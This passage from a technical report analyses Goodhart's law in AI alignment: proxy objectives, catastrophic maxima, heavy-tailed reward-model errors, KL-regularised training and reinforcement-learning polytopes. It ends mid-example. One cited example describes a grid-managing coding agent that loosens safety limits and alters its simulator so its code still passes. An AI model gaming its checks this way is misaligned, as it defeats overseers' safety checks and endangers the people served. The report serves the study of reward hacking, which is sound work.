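Cross and colleagues call such sets "not terribly natural", but a fixed total that someone must share out in full has the same property. Suppose a fund has to give away one million dollars, and a dollar does twice as much good at charity A as at charity B. If the fund's proxy ranks B above A, the fund gives everything to B, which is the worst feasible outcome. If the fund may leave money unspent, the worst outcome is to give nothing, and giving everything to B is halfway between the worst and the best.

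## How likely is a proxy with a disastrous maximum?

Someone could accept every theorem so far and still expect the proxies that training produces to be fine.

### The objection from existence

The objection is that the theorems are a poor guide to what training produces, because each proves only that a bad proxy exists, and the narrow cone in the continuous case is contrived, as Cross and colleagues admit. On this argument, learning algorithms favour natural functions over contrived ones, and a natural function that passes a strict test will have a good state at its maximum.

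Some dangerous proxies are contrived, but those that omit or misweigh what people value can come from ordinary mistakes, like the one that led the fund in the previous section to give everything to the worse charity.

Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning models tend to learn simple functions. But a simple function may not be natural in the sense the objection needs, since an average exam mark, for example, is much simpler than a good education.

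The last step is the most doubtful, because even errors that favour no particular state can determine which state scores highest. Suppose a world has 2²⁰ states (about a million), none of them truly worth more than 0.9. A proxy scores each state correctly with probability 0.9999 and otherwise gives it a random score between 0 and 1. It makes about 105 errors, and the chance that at least one of them scores above 0.9 is over 99.99%, so the top-scoring state is almost certainly one the proxy scored wrongly.

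However, luck determines which mistake it is. On average the top-scoring state is as good as a state picked at random, so if typical states are much worse than the best, an optimiser can easily lose most of the available value under errors like these. The chance that it ends up in the single worst state is about one in a million.

### Simplicity priors

Quantifying the likelihood of catastrophe requires a prior, which gives every proxy a probability before any testing. The obvious candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives each function the probability that a random string of bits is a program for it. Functions with short programs therefore get most of the probability.

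This seems to favour the objection. If adding a cone to the true value function makes its program 100 bits longer, the version with the cone is roughly 10³⁰ times less probable than the true function. Passing the test doesn't change this ratio, because both functions pass.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, a simplicity prior requires choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Cross and colleagues point out that this choice can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

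A standard construction shows why. Given any universal machine, we can build a new one that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, the new machine outputs one particular catastrophic proxy. Otherwise, it runs the rest of the program on the old machine. The new machine can still run every program the old one could, but the catastrophic proxy has at least half the probability.

The same proxy becomes improbable if the machine outputs the true value function when the first bit is 0, and runs anything else only after reading a hundred 1s. The proxy's probability is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

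People who use simplicity priors usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data, but that holds only if the data distinguish between the candidates. The true function and the version with the cone both pass a fixed test, so the result doesn't change their relative probability, which still depends on the choice of machine.

None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. A machine built to favour one disastrous proxy is poor evidence about neural networks. The construction shows only that an appeal to simplicity doesn't settle how likely such a proxy is. Cross and colleagues conclude that a result would need a stronger assumption about the machine that corresponds to a real training process.

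A usable prior would have to describe which functions a particular architecture, data set and training method tend to produce, and researchers would have to choose it without looking at which proxies are catastrophic. They could estimate part of it by training many proxies from different random starts and examining the states each one scores highest. But if they found no disaster in a hundred independently trained proxies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The estimate would also cover only the high-scoring states that the search found.

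### Catastrophe measured against two baselines

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell an agent about true value before the agent can safely pursue the resulting proxy. This lets them avoid choosing a prior over proxies. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about.

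Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The higher one, "contemporary value", is the best expected true value achievable by a policy chosen without information about the environment or about what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

For the lower one, "primordial value", the agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function that carries no information about what people want. Suppose an untrained network converts a superintelligent robot's camera images into rewards. The robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images the network happened to score highly.

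Performance counts as catastrophic if expected true value falls below a threshold between the two baselines. The threshold must exceed primordial value by at least half a standard deviation of the true value that such an agent achieves. It can still be far above the lowest possible value, so the results don't imply that the agent reaches the worst state.

The definition is useful only if the gap between the baselines is wide, and in some worlds there is no gap. At the railway junction, an agent with a random objective would choose each of the four states equally often, so the expected true value is 0.5. Setting the switches at random also gives 0.5. Marklund and colleagues think the gap is wide in complex environments because most outcomes that a very capable agent could choose would be nearly worthless to people. They support this with informal examples such as the robot.

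### How many bits a safe proxy needs

The main theorem is easiest to understand in a special case. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes. Each has probability s of being safe, which gives it a true value of 1, and otherwise has a true value of 0. The environment makes each outcome attainable with probability a. All of this is independent across outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable.

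The agent does know, and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. For that outcome to be safe with probability at least t, where t is above s, the proxy must carry at least

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about true value. "Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about true value.

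To see why, we can sort the outcomes at random into 1/a groups and have the environment make one group attainable, also at random. Each outcome then has the same chance of being attainable as before. Since the designer can't predict which group it will be, the highest-scoring outcome in each group must usually be safe. Raising the chance that a group's highest-scoring outcome is safe from s to t takes at least the amount of information in square brackets, which is a KL divergence measured in bits. Values in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the amounts add up.

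Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time. The bracketed term is then about 17.5 bits. For the 90% threshold to lie between the baselines, an uninformed policy must produce a safe result more often than that, say 95% of the time.

| Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 17,500 bits | 2.2 kilobytes |
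| 1 in a million | 17.5 million bits | 2.2 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 17.5 billion bits | 2.2 gigabytes |

A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit. In the case shown in the middle row, a proxy built entirely from such choices would need at least 17.5 million of them.

The bound is fairly tight in this example. A designer could list safe outcomes and have the proxy score everything on the list above everything else. When attainability is one in a thousand, a list of about 2,300 safe outcomes includes an attainable one 90% of the time. The list takes about 49,000 bits, at about 21 bits per outcome, which is less than three times the minimum.

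The requirement depends far more on how likely each outcome is to be attainable than on how rare safe outcomes are. Each group would need about 9 more bits if safe outcomes were a thousand times rarer, whereas the whole requirement would be a thousand times larger if each outcome were a thousand times less likely to be attainable.

In the general theorem, true values can lie between −1 and 1, and the agent may be able to reach an outcome only with some probability. The theorem replaces t with the safety threshold, s with primordial value plus half a standard deviation, and a with the expected attainability of the most attainable outcome.

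Marklund and colleagues apply it to a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one record might take terabytes, and they suggest that a designer would need to specify millions or billions. This estimate seems too high unless safe records are extremely rare, because the designer only needs enough information to find one safe record. If one in a million records were safe, that would take about 20 bits, however long the records were.

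### Can judgements about value generalise?

The strongest assumption is that true values are independent across outcomes. From the fact that one outcome is terrible, you can then infer nothing about another, even if the two differ only by a single character in a log file. No general rule can help, because there are no regularities for it to describe.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages a power grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a major blackout. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can fix any failure once it is identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.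 This is a good argument if each fix prevents only one failure. A rule against interfering with safety checks would cover both loosening the limits and altering the simulator, if the agent could learn to apply it as people would.

A proxy doesn't need much information about true value if true value has a short description. If the designer knows that f is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, 10,000 bits identify it exactly, so no proxy needs more than that, however hard individual outcomes are to attain.

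A further theorem partly relaxes the assumption. It divides the outcomes into known classes, where true value is the same throughout each class and independent between classes. The bound has the same form, but attainability now means the agent's chance of reaching any outcome in a class. One might expect this to lower the bound a great deal, since the agent can reach a large class through any of its many outcomes.

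Whether the requirement falls depends on how attainability varies within a class. Suppose each class has a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, a class has a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the requirement falls from 17.5 million bits to about 28. If the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable, and each policy leads to one certain outcome, the requirement doesn't fall.

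Marklund and colleagues consider the second case closer to the truth, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. That is reasonable for classes of near-identical records, but people's judgements often cover much broader classes. In nearly every environment, a capable grid operator could keep the power on without disabling safety checks. If all such outcomes were equally good, they would form a single class that is almost always attainable, and the bound would shrink to roughly 17.5 bits. Real value isn't perfectly constant over so broad a class, so the true requirement could be much higher. Most of the disagreement is about how broad the classes are, which the theorem doesn't determine.

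Two other assumptions matter. The first is that true value is independent of which outcomes are attainable, although people have spent a long time making the things they value easier to get. The second is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this second assumption in practice by having the agent ask for feedback as it goes, so that the designer would not have to specify values for outcomes that never become attainable.

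### A little information and a little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then, for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget, optimised with limited power, does better than the best uninformed policy.

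The optimiser applies Boltzmann weighting to policies, starting from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed ones. The proxy is cf plus random noise that is independent of f, where c is a small positive number. Shrinking c makes the proxy's information about f arbitrarily small. By the covariance formula, expected true value rises with k at k = 0, at a rate of c times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive k increases expected true value.

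The gain can be tiny. Suppose each of two policies leads to its own outcome, which is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries less than 0.004 bits of information. Boltzmann weighting with k = 1 raises expected true value from 0.5 to about 0.509.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, just as Cross and colleagues' theorems guarantee that a catastrophic one exists. It doesn't cover a proxy that overrates a common bad output, where true value falls as soon as optimisation begins. It also doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation without already knowing f.

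### The dispute over fragile value

Cross and colleagues trace the idea that human value is "fragile" to a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, a world optimised for a slightly altered version of human values would be almost worthless judged by the original values. In the usual examples, the written-down values omit something entirely. Without boredom, the universe becomes endlessly repetitive, and without consciousness, there may be nobody to enjoy it.

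In the post *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace suspects that these examples reflect the mistakes people make when they write values down by hand. Someone describing a face may forget to mention nostrils. A model trained on pictures of faces still makes errors, but usually produces something that looks very like a face. Learned values might be imperfect in a similar way and still lead to a very good future.

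A reader replied that any maximiser would find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality, and mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Marklund and colleagues likewise cite work from 2015 in which neural networks made high-confidence predictions about unrecognisable images.

The reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with faces. A face generator samples images that resemble its training data, whereas a maximiser looks for the image with the highest possible score. Sampling corresponds to zero k and maximising to very large k, and a model that is reliable at one may be unreliable at the other. Adversarial examples show that bad inputs with high scores exist, but a maximiser will choose one only if it scores higher than every good input and the optimiser is strong enough to find it. Learned reward models do have false maxima, but that alone doesn't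 establish how bad the states at those maxima are.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we measure fragility by how much the true value of the outcome changes when the objective changes slightly. This depends on the kind of change and on the optimiser. Under unlimited optimisation, for example, true value is robust to a small error at every state but fragile to a narrow cone, even though the cone changes the proxy very little on average. When k is small, the cone does almost no harm.

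People also use the word for several claims that can be true or false separately. Slightly different values might lead to very different worlds under extreme optimisation, even if most people's values would become the same after enough reflection. Whether powerful AI systems will optimise anything to an extreme is a separate question. Some goals are also easy to satisfy. A system with a goal of making at least one paperclip would leave far more room for people's goals than one with a goal of making as many as possible.

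Grace's other argument is mainly about whether extreme optimisation of a fixed objective will happen. If an AI system took over the world suddenly, its errors might become permanent. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, and the result would depend on whether people did so faster than the systems' influence grew. Grace notes that corporations and political processes already pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, while laws and social pressure restrain them. The argument could be right even if value is extremely fragile once nobody can make corrections.

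### Reward hacking in large state spaces

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, concludes that with large task spaces and finite samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable" for bounded agents. These agents have limited computing power and learn about the states by sampling them, and their samples include too few of the rare states where losses are high.

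A hundred yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so a billion samples would include fewer than one state in 10²¹.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, models alignment as an exchange of messages between humans and AI systems about objectives. Each objective gives every state in a finite set a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. With one objective, two agents and D states, on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough, even if the agents start with different priors. That many messages is impractical when D is 2¹⁰⁰, and Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages add a slowdown that is exponential in D.

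This kind of agreement is about averages, so even if the agents reached it, they could still disagree completely about a rare state that an optimiser might choose.

Poor coverage doesn't guarantee a disaster either. It allows errors at unsampled states, but an agent that generalises well may still value those states correctly. When it does make errors, it may score bad states too low, which doesn't make any of them the proxy's maximum. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, rather than covering all of it evenly.

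"Reward hacking" can also refer to something much milder than catastrophe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions. They call a pair hackable if some change of policy raises expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. On a sufficiently rich set of policies, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. But the two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders might both be excellent, so the policy that maximises a hackable proxy can still be nearly the best.

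## Goodhart's law, independent errors and what boundedness changes

Manheim and Garrabrant trace the failures that go by the name of Goodhart's law to four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the proxy is true value plus random error, the highest-scoring states tend to have both a high true value and a large positive error, so their true value tends to be lower than their score. Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. States that score 4 then have an average true value of 2, half their score but well above the overall average of 0. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact proxy also selects for its error.

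Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches states unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. In one version, the proxy is too simple. Suppose true value is x − 0.1x² for x from 0 to 12, and people have only seen states with x below 1. The proxy g = x is never wrong by more than 0.1 in those states. But true value peaks at 2.5 when x is 5 and falls to −2.4 when x is 12, so maximising the proxy leads to the worst state. In the other version, the relationship between the proxy and true value changes at some boundary, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can measure.

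Causal failure happens only when someone intervenes rather than just selects. A teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the proxy without teaching the pupils anything. An intervention can also act on a shared cause. Scores on two tests may agree partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the scores may agree less after that, even if no pupil is worse off. This can happen even if everyone understood the original relationship, because the intervention changes it.

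Adversarial failure involves other agents with their own goals. The best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In another form, one agent exploits a selection that another is about to make. Suppose a regulator will favour options with a high f + e, while a lobbyist wants some other quality h. Let e and h each be +1 or −1, independently. The lobbyist first removes every option where e and h have opposite signs. This alone doesn't make h = +1 more common, since half the remaining options still have h = −1. But the regulator then favours options with e = +1, and all of those have h = +1.

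When probability concentrates on a bad outcome that maximises the proxy, the failure is mainly extremal. The functions f and g stay fixed, nobody else acts, and the damage comes from the outcomes with the highest proxy values. Regressional failure adds a shortfall that occurs even when nothing unusual happens among those outcomes.

Causal failure can change the average true value among states with a given score, which Boltzmann weighting never does. For example, after the register is altered, a school with an average of 95 is no longer the kind of school that used to earn 95. Adversaries can also change the scores, the starting probabilities or the feasible set in response to the optimiser. Not every proxy is harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

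### Errors that are independent of true value

The regressional case has an exact solution under Boltzmann weighting. Write the proxy as g = f + e, and suppose the error e is independent of true value f under the starting distribution. Since exp(k(f + e)) is exp(kf) times exp(ke), the probability that true value is v and the error is u becomes

P(f = v) exp(kv) × P(e = u) exp(ku) / Z(k).

The normalising constant Z(k) also splits into a factor for f and a factor for e. Adding up over all errors therefore leaves

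P_k(f = v) = P(f = v) exp(kv) / Z_f(k), where Z_f(k) = the sum over all values w of P(f = w) exp(kw).

The error no longer affects the distribution of true value, which is exactly what it would have been if the optimiser had worked on f directly with the same k. Expected true value therefore never falls and tends to the highest level available.

For example, let the true value be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let 1% of states have an error of 3 while the rest have none. The table compares independent errors with the same errors placed only on states with true value 0.

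| k | Expected true value, independent errors | Expected true value, errors only on worthless states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.002 |

Both proxies have equally large and equally common errors, and only the placement of the errors differs.

Independent errors still add to the KL divergence, which is the sum of one part for f and one for e. At k = 5 in the first case, the total is about 5.3 nats, of which only 0.65 comes from improving true value.

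The end point doesn't depend on Boltzmann weighting. If the true value f and the error e are bounded and independent, the highest possible score is the highest f plus the highest e. A state that scores within ε of this total must have a true value within ε of the best, because its error can't exceed the highest e. An optimiser on a bounded set can therefore reach the worst state only if the errors depend on the states' true values.

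With other methods, expected true value can fall before it recovers. In the first case above, best-of-n raises it to 0.96 with seven draws, then lowers it to 0.75 with about 138, because worthless states with an error of 3 outscore good states with no error. With more draws, it rises back towards 1 as the sample becomes more likely to include a good state with an error of 3.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, show why such a dip cannot go below the starting average. For any fixed value of the error, requiring the total score to pass a threshold removes only the states with the lowest true values, so the average of the rest is at least the original average. Since this holds for every value of the error, it holds overall. The argument also covers best-of-n, which is equivalent to choosing a threshold at random.

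Exact independence is a strong condition in a finite world, because the best states must have the largest errors as often as any other states. Rare random errors, like those in the earlier world of a million states, may not meet this condition, so they can still lead to the worst state by bad luck.

### Errors with no upper limit

The calculation above needs Z(k) to be finite, but it may be infinite if errors can be arbitrarily large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tx) P(e > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are the standard example. For a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(ke) is infinite for every k above zero, so the Boltzmann weights can't be normalised and the distribution p_k doesn't exist.

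Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that an optimiser can instead pick a very high threshold and move a small amount of probability above it. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5.

| Threshold | Probability above it after the move | Expected error | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
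| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 151.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,501.5 | 0.00005 |

The expected error grows tenfold at each step while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The average of a light-tailed quantity cannot grow this way, because Kwa and colleagues prove that it must return to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. If true value lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of D nats can change its expectation by at most √(D/2), which is 0.005 in the last row. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while true value gains nothing, and this result doesn't require independence.

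In these examples nearly all the probability stays where it was, and the average rises because of a tiny chance of an enormous score. Cross and colleagues' probability condition excludes such gambles, but they note that philosophers disagree about whether a coherent system of values has to accept them.

The result matters for language models because developers often train them to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty cannot guarantee that a high reward reflects any improvement. (The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of its logarithm, would be about 10¹⁵ in the last row.)

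Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true value could also rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because once the expected reward is large, making rare errors more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

A bounded reward would remove the problem but can introduce another. If developers cap a stock-trading agent's rewards, the agent has no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

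Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found only text that the language model was extremely unlikely to write. Changing the language model to produce the best example 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the expected reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

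### How the tail decides the end point

When Boltzmann weighting isn't available, one can keep only the states that score above a threshold t and raise t. A state with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Compared with a state worth 0, its chance of passing is higher by a factor of

P(e > t − v) / P(e > t).

If errors are independent and exponential, with P(e > x) = exp(−λx), this factor is exp(λv) for any t above the highest true value. Boltzmann optimisation of true value itself would give the same weight at k = λ. Raising the threshold further therefore leaves average true value unchanged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a true value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. In that case, with λ = 10, the average reaches 0.90 once the selection keeps a tenth of the states, and it stays there even if the selection keeps only one in a billion.

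With normal errors of standard deviation σ, the factor is roughly exp(tv/σ²), so raising the threshold acts like raising k, and true value keeps improving. With power-law errors, the factor tends to 1 as the threshold rises. Passing a threshold of a million takes an enormous error whether the true value is 0 or 1, so selection barely favours 1 over 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study this power-law case. As a simple numerical example, suppose true value is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)³ for x of at least 0.01. The average error is only 0.015, and the proxy's correlation with true value is above 0.999.

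| Share of states kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.500 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.917 |
| 1 in 2.7 million | 0.667 |
| 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.524 |

True value peaks at about 0.991, when the selection keeps roughly the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that keeping a smaller share than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the original correlation, may be counterproductive. Here the rule gives 3%, the right order of magnitude. For a correlation of 0.99 it gives 14%, and for 0.9 it gives nearly half.

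Thomas and Kwa prove that true value returns to its starting average for a broad class of independent heavy-tailed errors. True value may be unbounded, as long as its upper tail is thinner than the error's by somewhat more than a factor of t. Intuitively, when the sum of two such quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. If true value has the sufficiently heavier tail, it is usually the huge one, and the proxy works extremely well at its highest values.

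This result also settles a puzzle in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations with log-normal errors, where true value seemed to rise, fall and then rise to a new high. They warn that the calculation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, true value must eventually return to its starting average because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed.

### What a bounded set excludes

If the set is bounded and the proxy and true value are both continuous, the error has a maximum. Z(k) is then finite for every k, and the proxy score cannot grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can take only a finite number of texts as input. They call an error "effectively heavy-tailed" if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

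Such an error can do nearly as much harm in practice. If the power-law error from the last example is cut off at 1,000, Boltzmann weighting exists for every k, and true value follows the same path as under direct optimisation. But reaching an expected true value of 0.90 takes a divergence of about 43 nats, compared with 1.3 under direct optimisation. At k = 0.05, the divergence is 36 nats and the average error is about 978, yet expected true value has risen only from 0.500 to 0.504. An optimiser limited to less than 36 nats would therefore raise the score sharply while barely improving true value.

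With selection by threshold, true value also falls back almost to 0.5, and it recovers noticeably only when the selection keeps fewer than about one state in 10¹⁷. The bound changes the limit, but the change appears only at a level of optimisation that few methods could reach.

### Errors that depend on true value

The usual objection to the results for independent errors is that independence is implausible. People worry about proxies because proxies work in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones, which is a kind of dependence. In a school, the error in exam marks comes partly from drilling, which takes time from other teaching, so the schools with the largest errors would tend to be the ones that do the least other teaching.

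El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting on a proxy can lower true value even if the proxy's errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero at every level of true value, and have the same variance at every level. In their construction, worse states have errors with thicker tails and true value has no lower limit, so true value falls without bound as selection gets stronger.

The same thing can happen on a bounded set. Let true value be 1 (good) or 0 (bad) with equal probability. Good states have errors of +0.5 or −0.5, equally often. Bad states have an error of +5 about 1% of the time and −0.05 otherwise. In both groups, the error has mean zero and variance 0.25. But the highest-scoring states are all bad, because some bad states score 5 and good states never score above 1.5. Under Boltzmann weighting, expected true value is 0.61 at k = 0.5 and 0.05 at k = 2, and it tends to zero as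 k grows.

The argument can also fail when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from that middle range. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the states that pass it tends to 1, not to 0 as they say, because states at the top of the range need a smaller error to pass. If the same errors had applied to every state, the average would have grown without limit.

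Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives definitions that don't assume independence. Besides the weak and strong versions described in the opening section, it defines two cases in which expected true value reaches its maximum as the threshold rises. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays positively correlated with true value among the states that pass the threshold, and the effect is benign if that correlation falls to zero.

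They prove results for two families. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal and true value has the larger variance, which makes the effect benign whatever the correlation between them. Without the variance condition, the effect can be harmful. If true value has a standard deviation of 1, error has a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation between them is −0.75, then by their formula the average true value falls by about 0.25 for each unit the threshold rises.

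In the second family, true value is exponentially distributed, with a minimum of zero, and the error follows a power law whose largest values tend to occur where true value is small. Average true value falls faster as the threshold rises when the error's tail is thinner, because in this family a thinner tail ties large errors more closely to low true values. At a threshold of 100, average true value is about 0.0001 if the error exceeds x with probability x⁻², and about 0.000001 if that probability is x⁻³.

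Majka and El-Mhamdi's proofs don't cover fully bounded problems, because true value has no upper limit in either family, but their definitions still apply. If true value and error are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between the proxy and true value among the highest-scoring states tends to 0.5 and true value tends to 1, so there is no Goodhart effect. The junction proxy has a strong Goodhart effect, because only the crash scores above 0.9.

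### Different end points under one name

The examples below all start with an expected true value of 0.5.

| Errors | Best feasible true value | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and exponential | 1 | 0.90 |
| Independent with a power-law tail | 1 | 0.50 |
| Only on the crash at the junction | 0.9 | 0 |

The first proxy delivers most of the available value, the second wastes the effort of optimising, and the third causes a disaster.

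Papers don't name these cases consistently. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the second case, where true value ends no higher than it began, while Cross and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for the lowest feasible value. The second case counts as strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, because true value falls as selection tightens, but as weak under the later definitions, because true value never approaches the minimum. Marklund and colleagues also describe their theorem as a formal version of Goodhart's law, but it concerns a different outcome, in which the agent does worse than a policy chosen without any information.

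Mixing these meanings can make an argument look stronger than it is. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) consider a strong failure the plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that errors can grow along the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, so the errors' tail is unlikely to be thinner than that of true value. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. But when errors are independent, a thick tail alone brings true value no lower than its starting average. Predicting a worse result also requires a reason to think the largest errors fall on bad states. Competition for limited resources is one such reason, as in the school that drills instead of teaching.

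Returning to the starting average is worse for some starting distributions than for others. For a language model, it means losing whatever the reward training was supposed to add. If the starting distribution gave every arrangement of the world's atoms an equal chance, the average outcome would be a world with nobody alive in it.

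## The bounded set of policies in reinforcement learning

The optimisers described so far could put any amount of probability on any feasible outcome. An agent that acts step by step has less control when chance also affects what happens next. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, the optimiser therefore chooses among policies. The set of policies is also bounded, and its shape explains much about how proxies fail.

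### From policies to a polytope

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many situations and takes one of finitely many actions. The situation and action together determine a reward and the probabilities of the next situation. Textbooks call these situations "states", but this report uses "state" to mean a whole outcome. A reward t steps from the start is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same situation.

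A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less:

η(s, a) = the sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(situation s and action a at step t).

Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives the expected return:

J = the sum over all s and a of η(s, a) R(s, a).

This is linear in η, so the average of two occupancy measures has the average of their returns.

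Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. No entry can be negative, and every visit to a situation s′ must come either from starting there or from an earlier step:

total visits to s′ = P(start in s′) + γ × the sum over s and a of η(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

Adding these equations up over all s′ gives T = 1 + γT, where T is the sum of all the entries. T is therefore always 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so the set is bounded. Because the conditions are all linear, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, or vertices. Every list that meets the conditions also belongs to some policy. Dividing each entry by the total visits to its situation gives that policy.

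*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) proves that every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The proof starts with a policy that randomises and subtracts as much as possible of a deterministic policy's occupancy measure. After rescaling, the remainder is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises less, and repeating the step leaves only deterministic policies. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, any policy's return is a weighted average of the returns of deterministic policies and cannot exceed the best of them. For any given reward, at least one vertex is therefore optimal.

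### How a vertex differs from an outcome

At the railway junction, an agent that sets both switches at once makes a single decision with four possible actions. The polytope is then a tetrahedron, and each vertex is one outcome.

In longer problems, an outcome is a whole history of situations and actions, and one deterministic policy can lead to many histories. The worst vertex is the policy with the lowest average return, but some of its histories may be fine. The worst single history may be unlikely under every policy, and then optimisation cannot make it certain.

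The proxy is also less flexible. With 100 situations and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but a reward function has only 200 entries. Changing one entry changes the score of every policy that takes that action in that situation, so a developer cannot accidentally overrate one policy without changing the scores of others, as the narrow cone did with outcomes.

Linearity also requires each reward to depend only on the current situation and action. If the agent sets the junction's switches one after the other, the second situation has to include the first switch's setting. Otherwise no reward function can reflect the fact that two turns cause a crash but one does not.

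### Why the path turns against the true reward

Consider a van that makes one motorway trip and then one town trip each day. On each trip it can drive fast or slowly. Let x be the probability of driving fast on the motorway and y the probability of driving fast in town. The policies form a square, whose corners are the four deterministic policies. (No discounting is needed, because the day ends after two trips.)

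Driving fast on the motorway is worth 4, but driving fast in town is worth −3 because of the danger to pedestrians. The true return is 4x − 3y. The proxy counts only the time saved, so its return is 4x + 2y.

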